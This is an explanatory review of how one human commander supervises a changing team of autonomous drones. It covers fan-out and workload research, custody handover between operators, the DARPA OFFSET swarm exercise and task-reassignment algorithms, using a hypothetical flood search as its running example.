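# One human commander and a changing team of autonomous agents: reassignment, handover and loss of control over subgroups

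## What does it mean for one person to command a changing team of autonomous agents?

Commanding a team of autonomous agents means giving goals to several drones, robots or computer programs at once, watching their progress and stepping in when something goes wrong. The agents do most of the work themselves. Delivery companies, armed forces and emergency services can all use such teams, though most of the research concerns uncrewed aircraft. The job is hard even with a fixed team, and on a real mission the team usually changes because batteries run down, machines fail, or a colleague at another base needs to borrow some of the drones.

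An agent is a vehicle, robot or program that carries out tasks without step-by-step human direction. The commander is the one person who sets goals for a team of agents and can change or stop what they do. A leader is any person or agent that may give orders to a given agent at a given time. The commander is one leader, and there may be others. A subgroup is a part of the team that shares a task, a place or a leader.

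In a hypothetical flood search, one commander at a western base has twelve drones in three subgroups of four. The river group follows the banks, the town group checks rooftops, and the valley group searches farms behind a line of hills. A second leader works from an eastern base on the far side of those hills. The hills can block the radio, so the commander sometimes loses contact with the valley group while the second leader can still reach it.

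Researchers have simulated similar missions. Pradhan, Keeler and colleagues (2024) gave one remote operator several small drones to watch a wildfire, and Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, used a search and rescue mission with a single operator. Earlier, Cohen and Hay (2003), in *A Graphical Interface for Managing Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, held that the user must be able to create groups and to address an order to a whole group, a few aircraft or just one.

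An agent's ability to act alone is separate from its leaders' permission to do so. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) uses "automation" for the capability and "autonomy" for the freedom to decide. Problems arise when an agent has more freedom than it can handle. If a valley drone's image software cannot tell a person from a sheep, the commander should not let that drone mark a farm as clear and move on.

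### Supervisory control

The commander's work is called supervisory control, which means setting goals and stepping in occasionally while the agents handle the moment-to-moment control. The engineer Thomas Sheridan shaped the idea over several decades. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance and is the source of the well-known scale of levels of automation. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compared supervisory control to managing people. A supervisor gives staff general directions, and the staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. The supervisor has to get involved less when the staff are more capable.

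In their strict definition, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself "closes a control loop", meaning that it acts, measures the result and corrects. For example, a drone in a gust measures its height, detects a drop of a metre, adds power and measures again, with no person involved. Their broader definition also includes a computer that turns an order into detailed actions without immediate feedback, such as software that only converts "search this field" into forty points to fly over. The two can look the same to the supervisor, because everything passes through the computer in both cases. The difference matters a lot when a drone is behind a hill, because only a drone that corrects itself can cope with wind that nobody forecast.

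The strict definition of 1984 has changed little. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, give Sheridan's 2021 version, in which people intermittently set subgoals for a computer that closes its own inner control loop.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps, which in the flood search look like this:

1. Plan: the commander divides the flooded area among the three subgroups.
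2. Instruct: the commander sends each subgroup its search area and its limits.
3. Monitor: the commander watches positions, batteries and pictures, and makes small adjustments.
4. Intervene: the commander breaks into the automatic operation, for instance to pull a drone away from a power line.
5. Learn: the commander uses what the first hour showed to plan the second.

These steps repeat at different rates. The commander monitors and adjusts continually, issues new instructions some time after an intervention, and applies lessons to planning only at long intervals. A changing team disrupts this pattern. If the plan assumed twelve drones and three leave, the commander has to return to planning while monitoring the other nine.

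Sheridan and Hennessy note that one supervisor may serve many low-level control systems but cannot be aware of everything that happens in them. They also conjecture that a loss of control through inappropriate action becomes more likely as the span of control widens and passes through more levels, unless subordinates can interpret a general order to fit local conditions. They did not test this conjecture, but it suggests why the number of agents cannot grow indefinitely and why sensible local behaviour matters so much.

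Some evidence suggests that commanders should not fly the aircraft themselves. Hussein and Abbass describe simulated foraging missions in which even simple, fully autonomous robot swarms outperformed people who controlled the robots' low-level actions. The same research found that people were better at adapting to unstructured environments, which would include a flooded valley.

### Approving, vetoing and setting goals

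Supervisory control does not specify how much say the commander has over each action. Suppose drone 9, in the valley group, detects something warm on a barn roof, and its software selects a descent to 30 metres for a closer look.

If the commander must approve each action, drone 9 hovers until the commander approves its descent. Engineers call this management by consent. Under management by exception, the commander can only veto, so drone 9 descends after, say, ten seconds unless the commander stops it. If the commander only sets goals in advance, with an order such as "find people, inspect anything warm, stay above 20 metres", drone 9 descends at once.

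Approving a request takes time, and eleven other drones may have requests that must wait while the commander deals with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argued in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that any estimate of how many aircraft one person can control has to include these waits, since a long enough wait could lead to a system failure.

The veto removes much of the waiting. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) studied one operator in charge of four aircraft and found that management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator vetoes it, did best on several measures. But in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell found signs that operators who could only veto had automation bias, the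 habit of accepting a computer's choice without checking it. Supervisors must also decide when to step in, a problem Dekker and Woods explored with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. Stepping in early means taking on work that the automation might have finished safely, but waiting leaves little time to fix anything.

Setting goals requires the least work from the commander during the flight and the most before it. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes such a design for fighter pilots who manage several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit, in which the pilot defines the objectives and priorities.

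In the flood search, these arrangements work very differently when hills block the radio. Under management by consent, drone 9 cannot get approval, so it hovers over the barn until its low battery forces it home. The veto also fails, though less obviously, because drone 9 cannot tell whether silence means that the commander agrees or that the ridge blocked a "stop". Goals and limits that the commander sent before the link broke still work.

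A team's level of autonomy can change during a mission, and Hussein and Abbass classify flexible systems by who may change it. In adaptable systems the human does, which adds work for a person who may already be overloaded. In adaptive systems the software does, and the human loses that authority. In mixed-initiative systems the human and the software share the decision, for example by letting the software act alone only when time is very short.

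### Four things that can change separately

When people say a commander "has" a drone, they may be referring to at least four separate things: the drone's task, its subgroup, who has custody of it, and who is legally responsible for it. Custody is the right and the practical ability to give an agent orders. Each of the four can change while the other three stay the same.

| What changes | In the flood search | What stays the same |
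|---|---|---|
| Task | Drone 3 stops following the bank and circles a stranded car | It is still in the river group, under the commander |
| Subgroup | Drone 5 moves from the town group to the river group but goes on filming the same bridge | Its task and its leader |
| Custody | The second leader takes over drone 10, which goes on searching the same farms | Its task and its subgroup |
| Legal responsibility | At noon a duty manager becomes legally answerable for drone 12 | The commander still gives it orders |

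Drone 3 is an example of reassignment, in which an agent gets a new task but keeps the same leader. Drone 10 is an example of handover, in which custody of an agent passes from one leader to another.

Drone 9 then flies behind the ridge, out of the commander's radio range. The commander still has the right to give it orders and is still legally responsible for it, but has lost the practical half of custody. A few minutes later the second leader, who has a clear signal, sees a family on a roof and sends drone 9 to them under an arrangement the two bases made that morning. Custody has now passed completely and the task has changed. The commander's screen, which shows the last information received, may still place drone 9 with the valley group, searching farms. If drone 9 then hits a power line, the commander may have to answer for a flight that someone else was directing.

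Whether that would happen depends on unsettled rules. *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, by Wolter and Davikoff, reports a NASA study of May 2022 in which six pilots, six air traffic controllers and one dispatcher talked through flights of large uncrewed cargo aircraft. The participants agreed on much of how one pilot should hand an aircraft to another, but reached no consensus on when legal responsibility should pass. The paper therefore uses "remote pilot" only for the person in physical control.

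Specialists use the word "responsibility" in different ways. Andy Lacher of NASA, whose talk appears in Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), defines authority as the power to give orders or make decisions, responsibility as the duty to carry out an assigned task, and accountability as the obligation to answer for what happened. By his definitions, a machine can have some authority and responsibility, but only people and their organisations can be accountable. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett, an aviation researcher, says that a human can delegate authority to a machine and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome. Her "responsibility" is close to Lacher's "accountability", so they disagree less than their wording suggests.

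### Why a team changes during a mission

Most changes have ordinary causes, and they do not all touch the same things.

- A drone fails. The team is one short, and another drone may have to take over its area.
- A battery runs low. The drone goes home and may return within the hour, by which time its old task may no longer exist.
- A more urgent task appears, such as a person on a roof. Some drones get new tasks and perhaps form a new subgroup under the same commander.
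- A shift ends. All twelve drones pass to a new commander at once, while every task and subgroup stays as it was.
- The commander has too much to do and passes some drones to someone else. Aviation researchers call this load-shedding.
- Another leader asks for help. The drones that go may change task, subgroup and leader in a single step.

Everyone has time to prepare for a handover at a shift change, but there is almost no time when the commander is overloaded, which is also when the commander is least able to explain the situation. Wolter and Davikoff similarly distinguish planned handovers at set points in a flight from unplanned ones caused by heavy workload or a broken radio link.

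It also matters whether the agents are interchangeable. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a team, whose members have distinct roles and skills, from a swarm, whose members are alike. Losing one of the twelve drones reduces search capacity by a twelfth if they all carry the same equipment, but losing drone 9 may end the night search if it has the only thermal camera.

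### From several people per aircraft to several aircraft per person

The idea of one person controlling many aircraft is older than the practice. As Cummings and Mitchell pointed out, several people still usually operated one aircraft in 2008. Ding, Powers and colleagues also described several operators per aircraft as typical in *Executive Decision Support*, and set out to have one operator control several aircraft instead.

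Some operators have since done so. Chancey and Politowicz cite the delivery company Zipline, which has one person for every 24 aircraft. Regulators at the July 2025 meeting that Aptima summarised said the maximum for crop spraying in New Zealand was three aircraft per person. In Europe the typical figure was four, and some operators had reached ten. The regulators also mentioned a display in which two pilots flew 600 drones, with four observers and a project manager. These ratios are little guide to a flood search, because drones in a display follow a script, while a search depends on what the drones find.

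Researchers write such arrangements as "m:N", read "m to N". Saephan and Sadler (2025) define an m:N operation as one in which m remote pilots jointly manage the flights of N aircraft. The flood search is 1:12 while the commander works alone, and comes closer to 2:12 once the second leader starts taking drones. NASA sponsors a working group on the subject. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems (UAS)* gives the group's new name as Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations, which describes its aim.

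Operators want one person to command a team of agents mainly because people are expensive and, in aviation, scarce. Crandall and colleagues cite the need to reduce staffing, while Wolter and Davikoff cite a shortage of pilots and rising demand for air cargo. For a rescue service, the benefit is that one trained person can search more ground before dark.

The savings are also a reason to let the team change. Wolter and Davikoff consider what would happen if each remote pilot kept every aircraft from take-off to landing, as airline crews do now. The company would have to find flights that begin and end within one shift. A pilot whose aircraft were scattered across the country would also have to keep track of the weather and traffic around each one, which would probably lower the number one pilot could manage. They therefore assumed that pilots would specialise in one area and one phase of flight,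 so every aircraft would routinely change hands in mid-flight.

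## How many agents can one person supervise, and what happens when the number changes?

Published estimates range from about four agents to more than a hundred, mostly because researchers have counted different things. A commander who must attend to each drone separately runs out of time between a handful and a dozen, but one who can send a single order to a whole subgroup can direct many more, until the drones start to need individual help. In both cases the limit depends on how long an agent can work alone and how much of the commander's time it takes when it needs help.

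### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Researchers calculate it from neglect time (NT), which is how long an agent performs acceptably without human attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the commander then needs to bring the agent back to standard.

Suppose that a drone in the flood search can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. The commander instructs drone 1 and turns away. Before drone 1 needs help again, there is time to deal with six other drones at 20 seconds each, so the commander can look after seven in all:

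FO = NT/IT + 1 = 120/20 + 1 = 7

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) derived fan-out this way in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, by counting how many interactions fit into one period of neglect and adding the original robot. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) had already reached the same ratio in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* by asking how much of a person's attention one robot takes up. In the example, each drone takes 20 seconds out of every 140, or a seventh of the commander's attention, so seven drones take all of it. Olsen and Goodrich used "interaction effort" where later versions use interaction time, because most of the work of directing a robot is mental, and an observer cannot tell whether someone at a screen is thinking about the robot or daydreaming.

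By the formula, one person can command more drones if they need help less often or if helping them takes less time. Olsen and Goodrich warn that these two goals can conflict. A robot that took its instructions in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could use up all the time saved. Neglect time can also rise because a robot is performing worse. At half speed, a robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer, but it gets less done.

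Neglect time also depends on the surroundings and on the level of performance the commander will accept. Crandall and colleagues describe how a robot's performance changes while the operator attends to something else. It drops almost at once if the robot is under direct manual control and stays level if the robot is fully autonomous. Cluttered surroundings make performance fall faster. Neglect time ends when performance falls below a chosen minimum, so a commander who insists on better work from every drone can supervise fewer of them.

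This helps explain the ratios companies achieve. Under the formula, Zipline's ratio of one person to 24 aircraft requires a neglect time 23 times as long as the interaction time. If each interaction took 20 seconds, an aircraft would have to fly alone for nearly eight minutes. That seems reasonable on a planned delivery route, but much less so for a search drone that keeps finding things the commander must look at.

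For teams of different kinds of robots, Crandall and colleagues replace the formula with a test of whether each robot can be left alone long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose five drones can each run alone for four minutes, but a sixth, with a thermal camera, needs help after one. Interacting with the other five for 20 seconds each takes 100 seconds, so the sixth drone fails the test. The test is stricter than necessary, because the commander could return to the thermal drone after every third interaction. But the commander would then have to schedule all the other interactions around that one drone. The type of drone added to a team can therefore matter more than the increase in numbers.

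Researchers can also measure fan-out directly. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the team stops improving, or giving an operator more robots than anyone could use and counting how many are working acceptably at any moment. Olsen and Wood developed such measurements further in *Fan-out*. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), their simulated search plateaued at about eight robots, though the plateau depends heavily on the task and some tasks have none.

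### The cost of waiting

The answer of seven assumes that the commander turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the wait is 20 seconds, as long as the interaction itself, the number of these drones one person can supervise falls from seven to 120/(20 + 20) + 1 = 4.

Drones wait mainly either because the commander is busy with another drone and a queue forms, or because the commander has not noticed the problem. In the second case, Drone 6 may be circling a chimney while the commander, with nothing else to do, looks at the wrong part of the map. Cummings and Mitchell call this a loss of situation awareness, meaning that the commander no longer has an accurate picture of what is going on.

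They measured both kinds with 12 people who each supervised four simulated military aircraft in two half-hour sessions. One session required seven changes of plan and the other required 13. Each participant had one of four displays: a table of the schedule, a coloured timeline, a timeline with the computer's recommendations, or a timeline with management by exception, which gave the operator 30 seconds to veto arming or firing.

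Agents waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, but 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. When Cummings and Mitchell put these waits into the formula for the busier session, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. Management by exception had the smallest drop, but even that design did not solve the problem of attention.

The display with recommendations warned operators about busy periods ahead and proposed ways to avoid them. Unexpectedly, when operators had nothing urgent to do, they kept trying to perfect the future schedule and lost track of what the aircraft were doing. Only three people used each display, so the comparison between displays is weak. The large share of unnoticed problems is more convincing because it appeared in both the quiet and the busy sessions.

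The exact form of the formula is open to some doubt because it counts every second of waiting as a second of the commander's work. That makes sense when the commander has missed a problem, because the time is lost. But when a drone waits in a queue, the commander is busy helping another drone, and the formula has already counted that work as interaction time. The length of the queue also depends on the number of drones, which the formula is supposed to predict. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, which is safer than treating it as an exact forecast.

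A simpler check also gives a limit of four drones. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each drone in the example takes a seventh of the commander's time, so four drones take 57% and five take 71%, just above that threshold.

### What the formula leaves out

Even with waiting included, the formula describes identical, independent drones. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if none can do another's job and none affects another's performance. Search drones are not independent, because drone 4 can take over drone 3's stretch of river if drone 3 fails, and twelve drones taking off from the same car park get in each other's way. Olsen and Goodrich describe "task saturation", the point at which extra robots stop being useful. A team can reach this point long before the commander is busy. For example,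 if there are only two rooftops to check, a third drone doesn't help.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the team. The commander has to remember what each drone is doing, what it can do and which mode its controls are in, and people can hold only a few such facts in mind at once. Switching from one drone to another also takes time, and Crandall and colleagues point out that a robot's performance may keep declining while the operator works out what has happened to it. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this switching time separately, because mouse clicks do not show when a person has finished catching up.

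Team size also depends on the commander's judgement of how long to leave a drone alone. Suppose a drone can work well for 120 seconds, but the commander doesn't quite trust it and checks it every 60. The commander then has time for only three others, which limits the team to four. A commander who trusts the drone too much and returns after 180 seconds leaves it working badly for a minute. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that takes this judgement into account. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) describes how the model splits neglect time into what the robot can do and how the person distributes attention. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, and the match between robot and person determines how close the team gets to it.

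In three experiments, Perkins found that the new model predicted fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, significantly better than the older models, which overestimated it. A rescue service that buys more capable drones may therefore gain very little until its commanders learn how long they can safely ignore the drones.

### One order for many agents

All the figures so far assume that the commander deals with one drone at a time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they work independently, but that robots given a single command share the interaction time. If a 20-second order covers a subgroup of four, the commander from the first example can supervise seven subgroups, or 28 drones.

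Commanding four drones as a subgroup works only while the same order suits all four. If one has a camera fault and another has drifted towards a power line, the commander has two separate problems that a group command can't solve. Perkins found a measurable trade-off in which group commands were necessary for large teams but reduced the operator's ability to see and direct individual agents. That ability matters a good deal in a changing team, because a failure or departure usually starts with one drone.

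### A field test with a hundred vehicles

The largest real-world test of group orders came from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 at an army training town at Fort Campbell. The mission was to gather information about the town, find a high-value target and secure it. Small aircraft and ground robots searched for printed tags that stood for people, clues and explosives. Some tags could also disable a vehicle by radio.

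The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. The commander ordered whole actions, such as surveying the outside of a building, and software could choose the vehicles. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan containing several of these orders, so one signal could send out a large part of the swarm.

Two people took turns as commander. The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. They counted 60 or more on a scale of 0 to 100 as overload. Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 reached that level, which amounts to about half an hour. That is 3.1% of the estimates, though Adams and colleagues report 3.2%.

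The researchers answer the question in their paper's title with an emphatic yes, and with good reason. The commanders worked shifts of up to three and a half hours through gusts of 28 miles per hour, failing radio networks and vehicles falling from the sky, conditions that laboratory studies rarely include. Their estimated workload stayed in the normal range most of the time.

Their results also show that the number of vehicles explains little by itself. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of overload in each shift.

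| Shift | Vehicles available | Commander | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | 80 simulated | First | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | First | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 16:30 | 26 simulated | Second | 0% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 physical, then 30 simulated as well | Second | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 31 physical | First | 0% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 physical | Second | 2.3% |

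The highest share of overload occurred when the commander was in charge of only 26 simulated vehicles, working from a hotel conference room because of rain. Two hours earlier, the same commander had been in charge of 80 and was hardly ever overloaded. The sensors recorded no speech that day, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, these results don't fit a simple rule that more vehicles mean more overload.

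The commanders' activities explain more. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the second commander launched the swarm at ten o'clock, and vehicles were soon blocking each other above the launch area. The highest workload estimate of the exercise, 70.2, came seven minutes later, while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still stuck and whether those coming back had finished their work or been disabled. A later overload lasted more than three and a half minutes and came while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

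The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the radio network was failing and the second commander was trying to issue orders to only 30 simulated vehicles. Half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out orders, and the workload estimates rose but mostly stayed normal. Uncertainty about the state of the team and the need to choose vehicles one by one had caused the earlier overload.

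The first commander later described the same two problems. In one shift, physical and simulated aircraft were available together, and the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew beside the real ones. In another shift, which the commander described as "flying blind", position reports arrived at least half a minute late.

The "yes" needs several qualifications, and the first concerns the figure of one hundred. On 16 November the second commander sent out 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. After the team added simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different ones. But these are totals over a period, and the number active at once fell steeply as the tags disabled vehicles. The clearest written figure for more than 100 under orders at the same time is for simulated vehicles,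 which could not block each other.

The commander alone directed the swarm, but other team members watched for danger, changed batteries and revived disabled vehicles. A team leader sometimes told the commander which actions to order. Both commanders had worked on the system for four years and helped to build it. A new recruit would probably find directing the swarm harder, though the exercise did not measure how much harder.

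The workload estimates could be too high or too low. The models behind them came from a laboratory task in which people supervised a single remotely piloted aircraft. These models sometimes misclassified stress as physical effort, which would exaggerate overload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model for visual workload. That could hide overload when there was most to see, and the first commander considered vision the largest part of the job. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values near the average.

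The study measured workload, not mission performance, so the claim that the missions succeeded rests on the team's own account. The printed tags were easy for the cameras to recognise, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition might add to the commander's work. The exercise is good evidence that a trained expert with a prepared plan and a support crew can deploy about a hundred vehicles over a mission, but much weaker evidence that one person can keep a hundred physical vehicles working at once.

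In the last shift both commanders worked together, each with half of the team's area, and 140 physical vehicles stood ready in the launch area. The first commander's estimated workload never reached overload, and that commander found the work easier than before. The second commander, whose workload nobody measured, found it harder. Adding a second person does not simply halve the work, since there was also more talk in the room and it was not always clear which commander had caused something near the boundary.

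### When the number changes

Fan-out describes a commander attending to the same drones in turn. When the team changes, the commander has to interrupt that cycle to plan again. Suppose the planning takes an extra minute, the drones' turns are evenly spaced, and each drone still needs 20 seconds of attention after 120 seconds alone. With seven drones, each waits a minute for its next turn, and the team loses seven drone-minutes of good work. With four, the waits are 60, 45, 30 and 15 seconds, or two and a half minutes in total. A commander who expects the team to change should therefore start with fewer drones than the formula allows.

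A change in the number of agents may also affect how hard the work feels. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies of this, with 16 and 18 participants. Participants watched seven-second clips in which a flock of simulated drones in four colours crossed a map. One drone vanished between two and four seconds into each clip. Participants then named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

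The researchers varied how much the number of drones changed from one clip to the next. In the first study, the flock had between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two. In the second, it had between 8 and 24, and the number changed by as many as 16. They then compared ratings of clips that had the same number of drones but came after clips with different numbers. For example, they could compare ratings of 12 drones when the previous clip had 12 and when it had 14.

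After a small decrease in the number of drones, people tended to rate the workload the same or higher than when the number had not changed. Hunt and colleagues call this "workload residue" from the harder clip. After a small increase, people tended to rate it the same or lower, as if starting with the smaller flock had made the larger one easier. Both patterns appeared with changes of two and four drones, though less clearly for decreases of four. They began to disappear with changes of eight and were absent with larger changes.

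Hunt and colleagues suspect that a large jump in the number of agents shocks people into a mental reset. Participants did describe large jumps as surprising, and some said they panicked when the number rose. But the researchers' third hypothesis, as first worded, predicted that larger jumps would produce larger deviations in workload, and the opposite happened. They count the hypothesis as supported because they also describe the predicted effect as a shock that overrides the other two effects, and this description fits the results much better.

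The whole pattern could also arise without any lingering mental effort, if people tend to repeat their previous rating. A person who has just rated 14 drones as a 5 may give 12 drones another 5 because the clips look alike. That would make ratings too high after a small decrease and too low after a small increase. After a large change the difference is obvious, so the person would reconsider the rating. The studies cannot distinguish between the two explanations because they relied on participants' own ratings and took no physiological measurements. They also had few participants, and Hunt and colleagues report no tests of statistical significance.

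The accuracy results may be more useful. Small changes in flock size made little difference to how often people named the right colour. After the flock grew by eight drones, though, people did worse than with an unchanged flock of the same size, and after it shrank by eight they did better. Yet the difference in reported workload was already fading for changes of that size. If the same happens in real operations, a commander who has just taken on eight more drones might miss things without feeling busier than usual, so it would be unwise to rely on the commander to report the problem.

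It is doubtful how much of this applies to a real mission. The participants had watched a five-minute instruction video, and their task was to notice something that software could usually report. They gave no orders, and they stopped to answer questions after every clip. A commander who loses three drones has to divide their search areas among the rest, and that decision may affect the mission for an hour. Hunt and colleagues similarly say that, in practice, operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

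They nevertheless suggest that designers could add drones in small steps and use larger changes to clear leftover workload. The first suggestion is easy to follow and probably harmless. The second seems premature, especially for increases, because a large increase made people less accurate. In the flood search, the commander could reasonably add four extra drones one or two at a time if nobody is in immediate danger. But delaying them while a family is on a roof would risk too much for an effect that researchers have seen only in short clips.

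Reducing the number of active drones may relieve a commander less than expected. In a 2024 experiment, people worked with different numbers of active robots while the inactive ones stayed in view. Emotional arousal rose with the number of active robots and with the length of the session. But the inactive robots still affected how people experienced time, which seemed to pass more slowly when there was only a single robot. *From One to Many* concludes that switching off part of a swarm is not a way to control an operator's sense of time. The experiment did not test workload, so it does not prove that idle robots tire a commander, but it gives designers a reason to test whether drones that have landed should stay on the main screen.

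## How are agents reassigned during a mission, and who decides?

When a drone fails or an urgent task appears, the working drones may need new tasks. In many systems, the commander chooses the tasks and allocation software assigns drones to them. The commander can overrule the software, but it can produce new plans much faster than a person can check them.

### Naming the drones, naming a group or leaving it to the software

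The commander in the OFFSET exercise could say who should carry out an order at three levels of detail, which Adams and colleagues describe.

At the most detailed level, the commander names each vehicle by its call sign. In the flood search, the commander might say "drones 3 and 7, film the north side of the school". The commander keeps full control but has to know which drones are free, which have enough battery and which carry the right camera. The OFFSET display showed these details when the commander pointed at a vehicle, so comparing eight vehicles meant pointing at all eight. Adams and colleagues say that choosing vehicles this way takes time, though they give no timings.

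The commander can also name a labelled group, and every vehicle with that label accepts the task. This is quicker but less precise. Drone 5, for example, now belongs to the river group but is still filming a bridge for the town. An order to the river group would take it away from the bridge, even if the commander had forgotten it was there.

Finally, the commander can leave the vehicles unspecified. The allocation software, which the OFFSET team called the dispatcher, then picks vehicles that have the right equipment and are close to the task. A survey of the outside of a building, for instance, requires a set number of aircraft with forward-facing cameras and one with a downward-facing camera. The commander could point at a building, order a survey and move on. This takes the least time, but the commander gives up the choice of vehicles. Because the software selects by equipment and distance,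 it may pick a drone with a thermal camera that the commander was saving for the night search.

The software's choice also depends on what vehicles do when they finish a task. In OFFSET, aircraft flew back to the launch area, while ground vehicles waited where they were. A ground vehicle was therefore often close to the next task, but an aircraft might have to fly back out.

### The assignment problem

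Picking the nearest suitable drone works well for a single order but can work badly when several tasks need drones at once, because the drone nearest to one task may be the only good choice for another.

Suppose three drones have to cover a rooftop (A), a bridge (B) and a farm (C). The table gives the flying times in minutes.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
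| Drone 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Drone 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The assignment problem here is to give each drone one task, and each task one drone, so that the total flying time is as short as possible.

The simplest method assigns the nearest pair first. Drone 1 is two minutes from A, so it gets A. The nearest remaining pair is drone 3 and C, at three minutes. That leaves drone 2 with B, eight minutes away, for a total of 2 + 3 + 8 = 13 minutes.

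Of the six possible plans, the best sends drone 1 to B, drone 2 to A and drone 3 to C, for a total of 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 minutes. Drone 1 flies two minutes longer than before, but drone 2 flies five minutes less. The nearest-first method misses this plan because it never changes its first assignment.

Twelve drones can be assigned to twelve tasks, one each, in about 479 million ways. Standard methods can find the best assignment without checking them all. The problem becomes much harder when drones must do several tasks in sequence, when some tasks need several drones, or when one task has to wait for another.

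Now suppose drone 3 fails. The other two drones must cover the rooftop (A) and the farm (C), because only the bridge can wait. Sending drone 1 to the rooftop and drone 2 to the farm takes a total of 2 + 9 = 11 minutes, while sending drone 1 to the farm and drone 2 to the rooftop takes 7 + 3 = 10. Drone 2 therefore keeps the rooftop, and drone 1 leaves the bridge for the farm.

The best plan depends on what the software minimises. If people are in danger at every site, the time of the last arrival may matter more than the total. Clare, Cummings and colleagues note in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that such software usually uses only the variables its designers identified in advance, with fixed weights. A commander may know that the family at the farm has a baby, but if the software has no variable for that, the information affects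 the plan only if the commander changes the task's priority or assigns a drone by hand.

### When a better plan is not worth switching to

A headwind then raises drone 1's estimated time to the farm from 7 minutes to 8.5. The current plan now takes 8.5 + 3 = 11.5 minutes in total, and the alternative still takes 11. Software that always follows the plan with the lowest total time will swap both drones to save half a minute.

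The swap is probably a mistake. Both drones have to turn, and the commander has to learn where two drones are going instead of one. The last arrival would also be later, at 9 minutes instead of 8.5. If the wind drops, the software may swap the drones back.

The two plans are equally good when drone 1 is exactly eight minutes from the farm. If the estimate alternates between 7.9 and 8.1 minutes, the software switches plans each time, and the drones may spend more time turning than the better plan could save.

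A switching threshold prevents this by requiring a minimum saving before the software changes the plan. With a threshold of one minute, the software would swap the drones only if drone 1's time to the farm rose above nine minutes, and swap them back only if that time then fell below seven. Between seven and nine minutes it keeps its current plan, so small changes in the wind have no effect.

With this threshold, the software will ignore real savings of up to a minute. A minute hardly matters in a survey of empty fields, but it could matter a great deal to someone in the water. It would make sense to set a lower threshold for urgent tasks and a higher one for routine work.

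*HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for supervising large robot fleets that keeps its plans stable by never interrupting a task already under way when it replans. It also plans only a limited number of tasks ahead, because new missions tend to invalidate long plans, and frequent changes to a long plan can make the assignments swing back and forth.

Replanning less often also helps, but it slows responses. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues varied how many tasks the robots had to finish before the software made a new plan. Waiting for six tasks instead of two cut total planning time from 9.3 seconds to 3.5 but raised the average response time by about 40%. The threshold, the ban on interruptions and the longer wait all make a team steadier by making it slower to use new information.

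### Central planning and auctions

In central planning, every drone reports its position and equipment to one computer, which calculates a plan for the whole team. The computer can compare all the options, and the commander has only one plan to review. But the method relies on the reports getting through, and the calculation can take too long.

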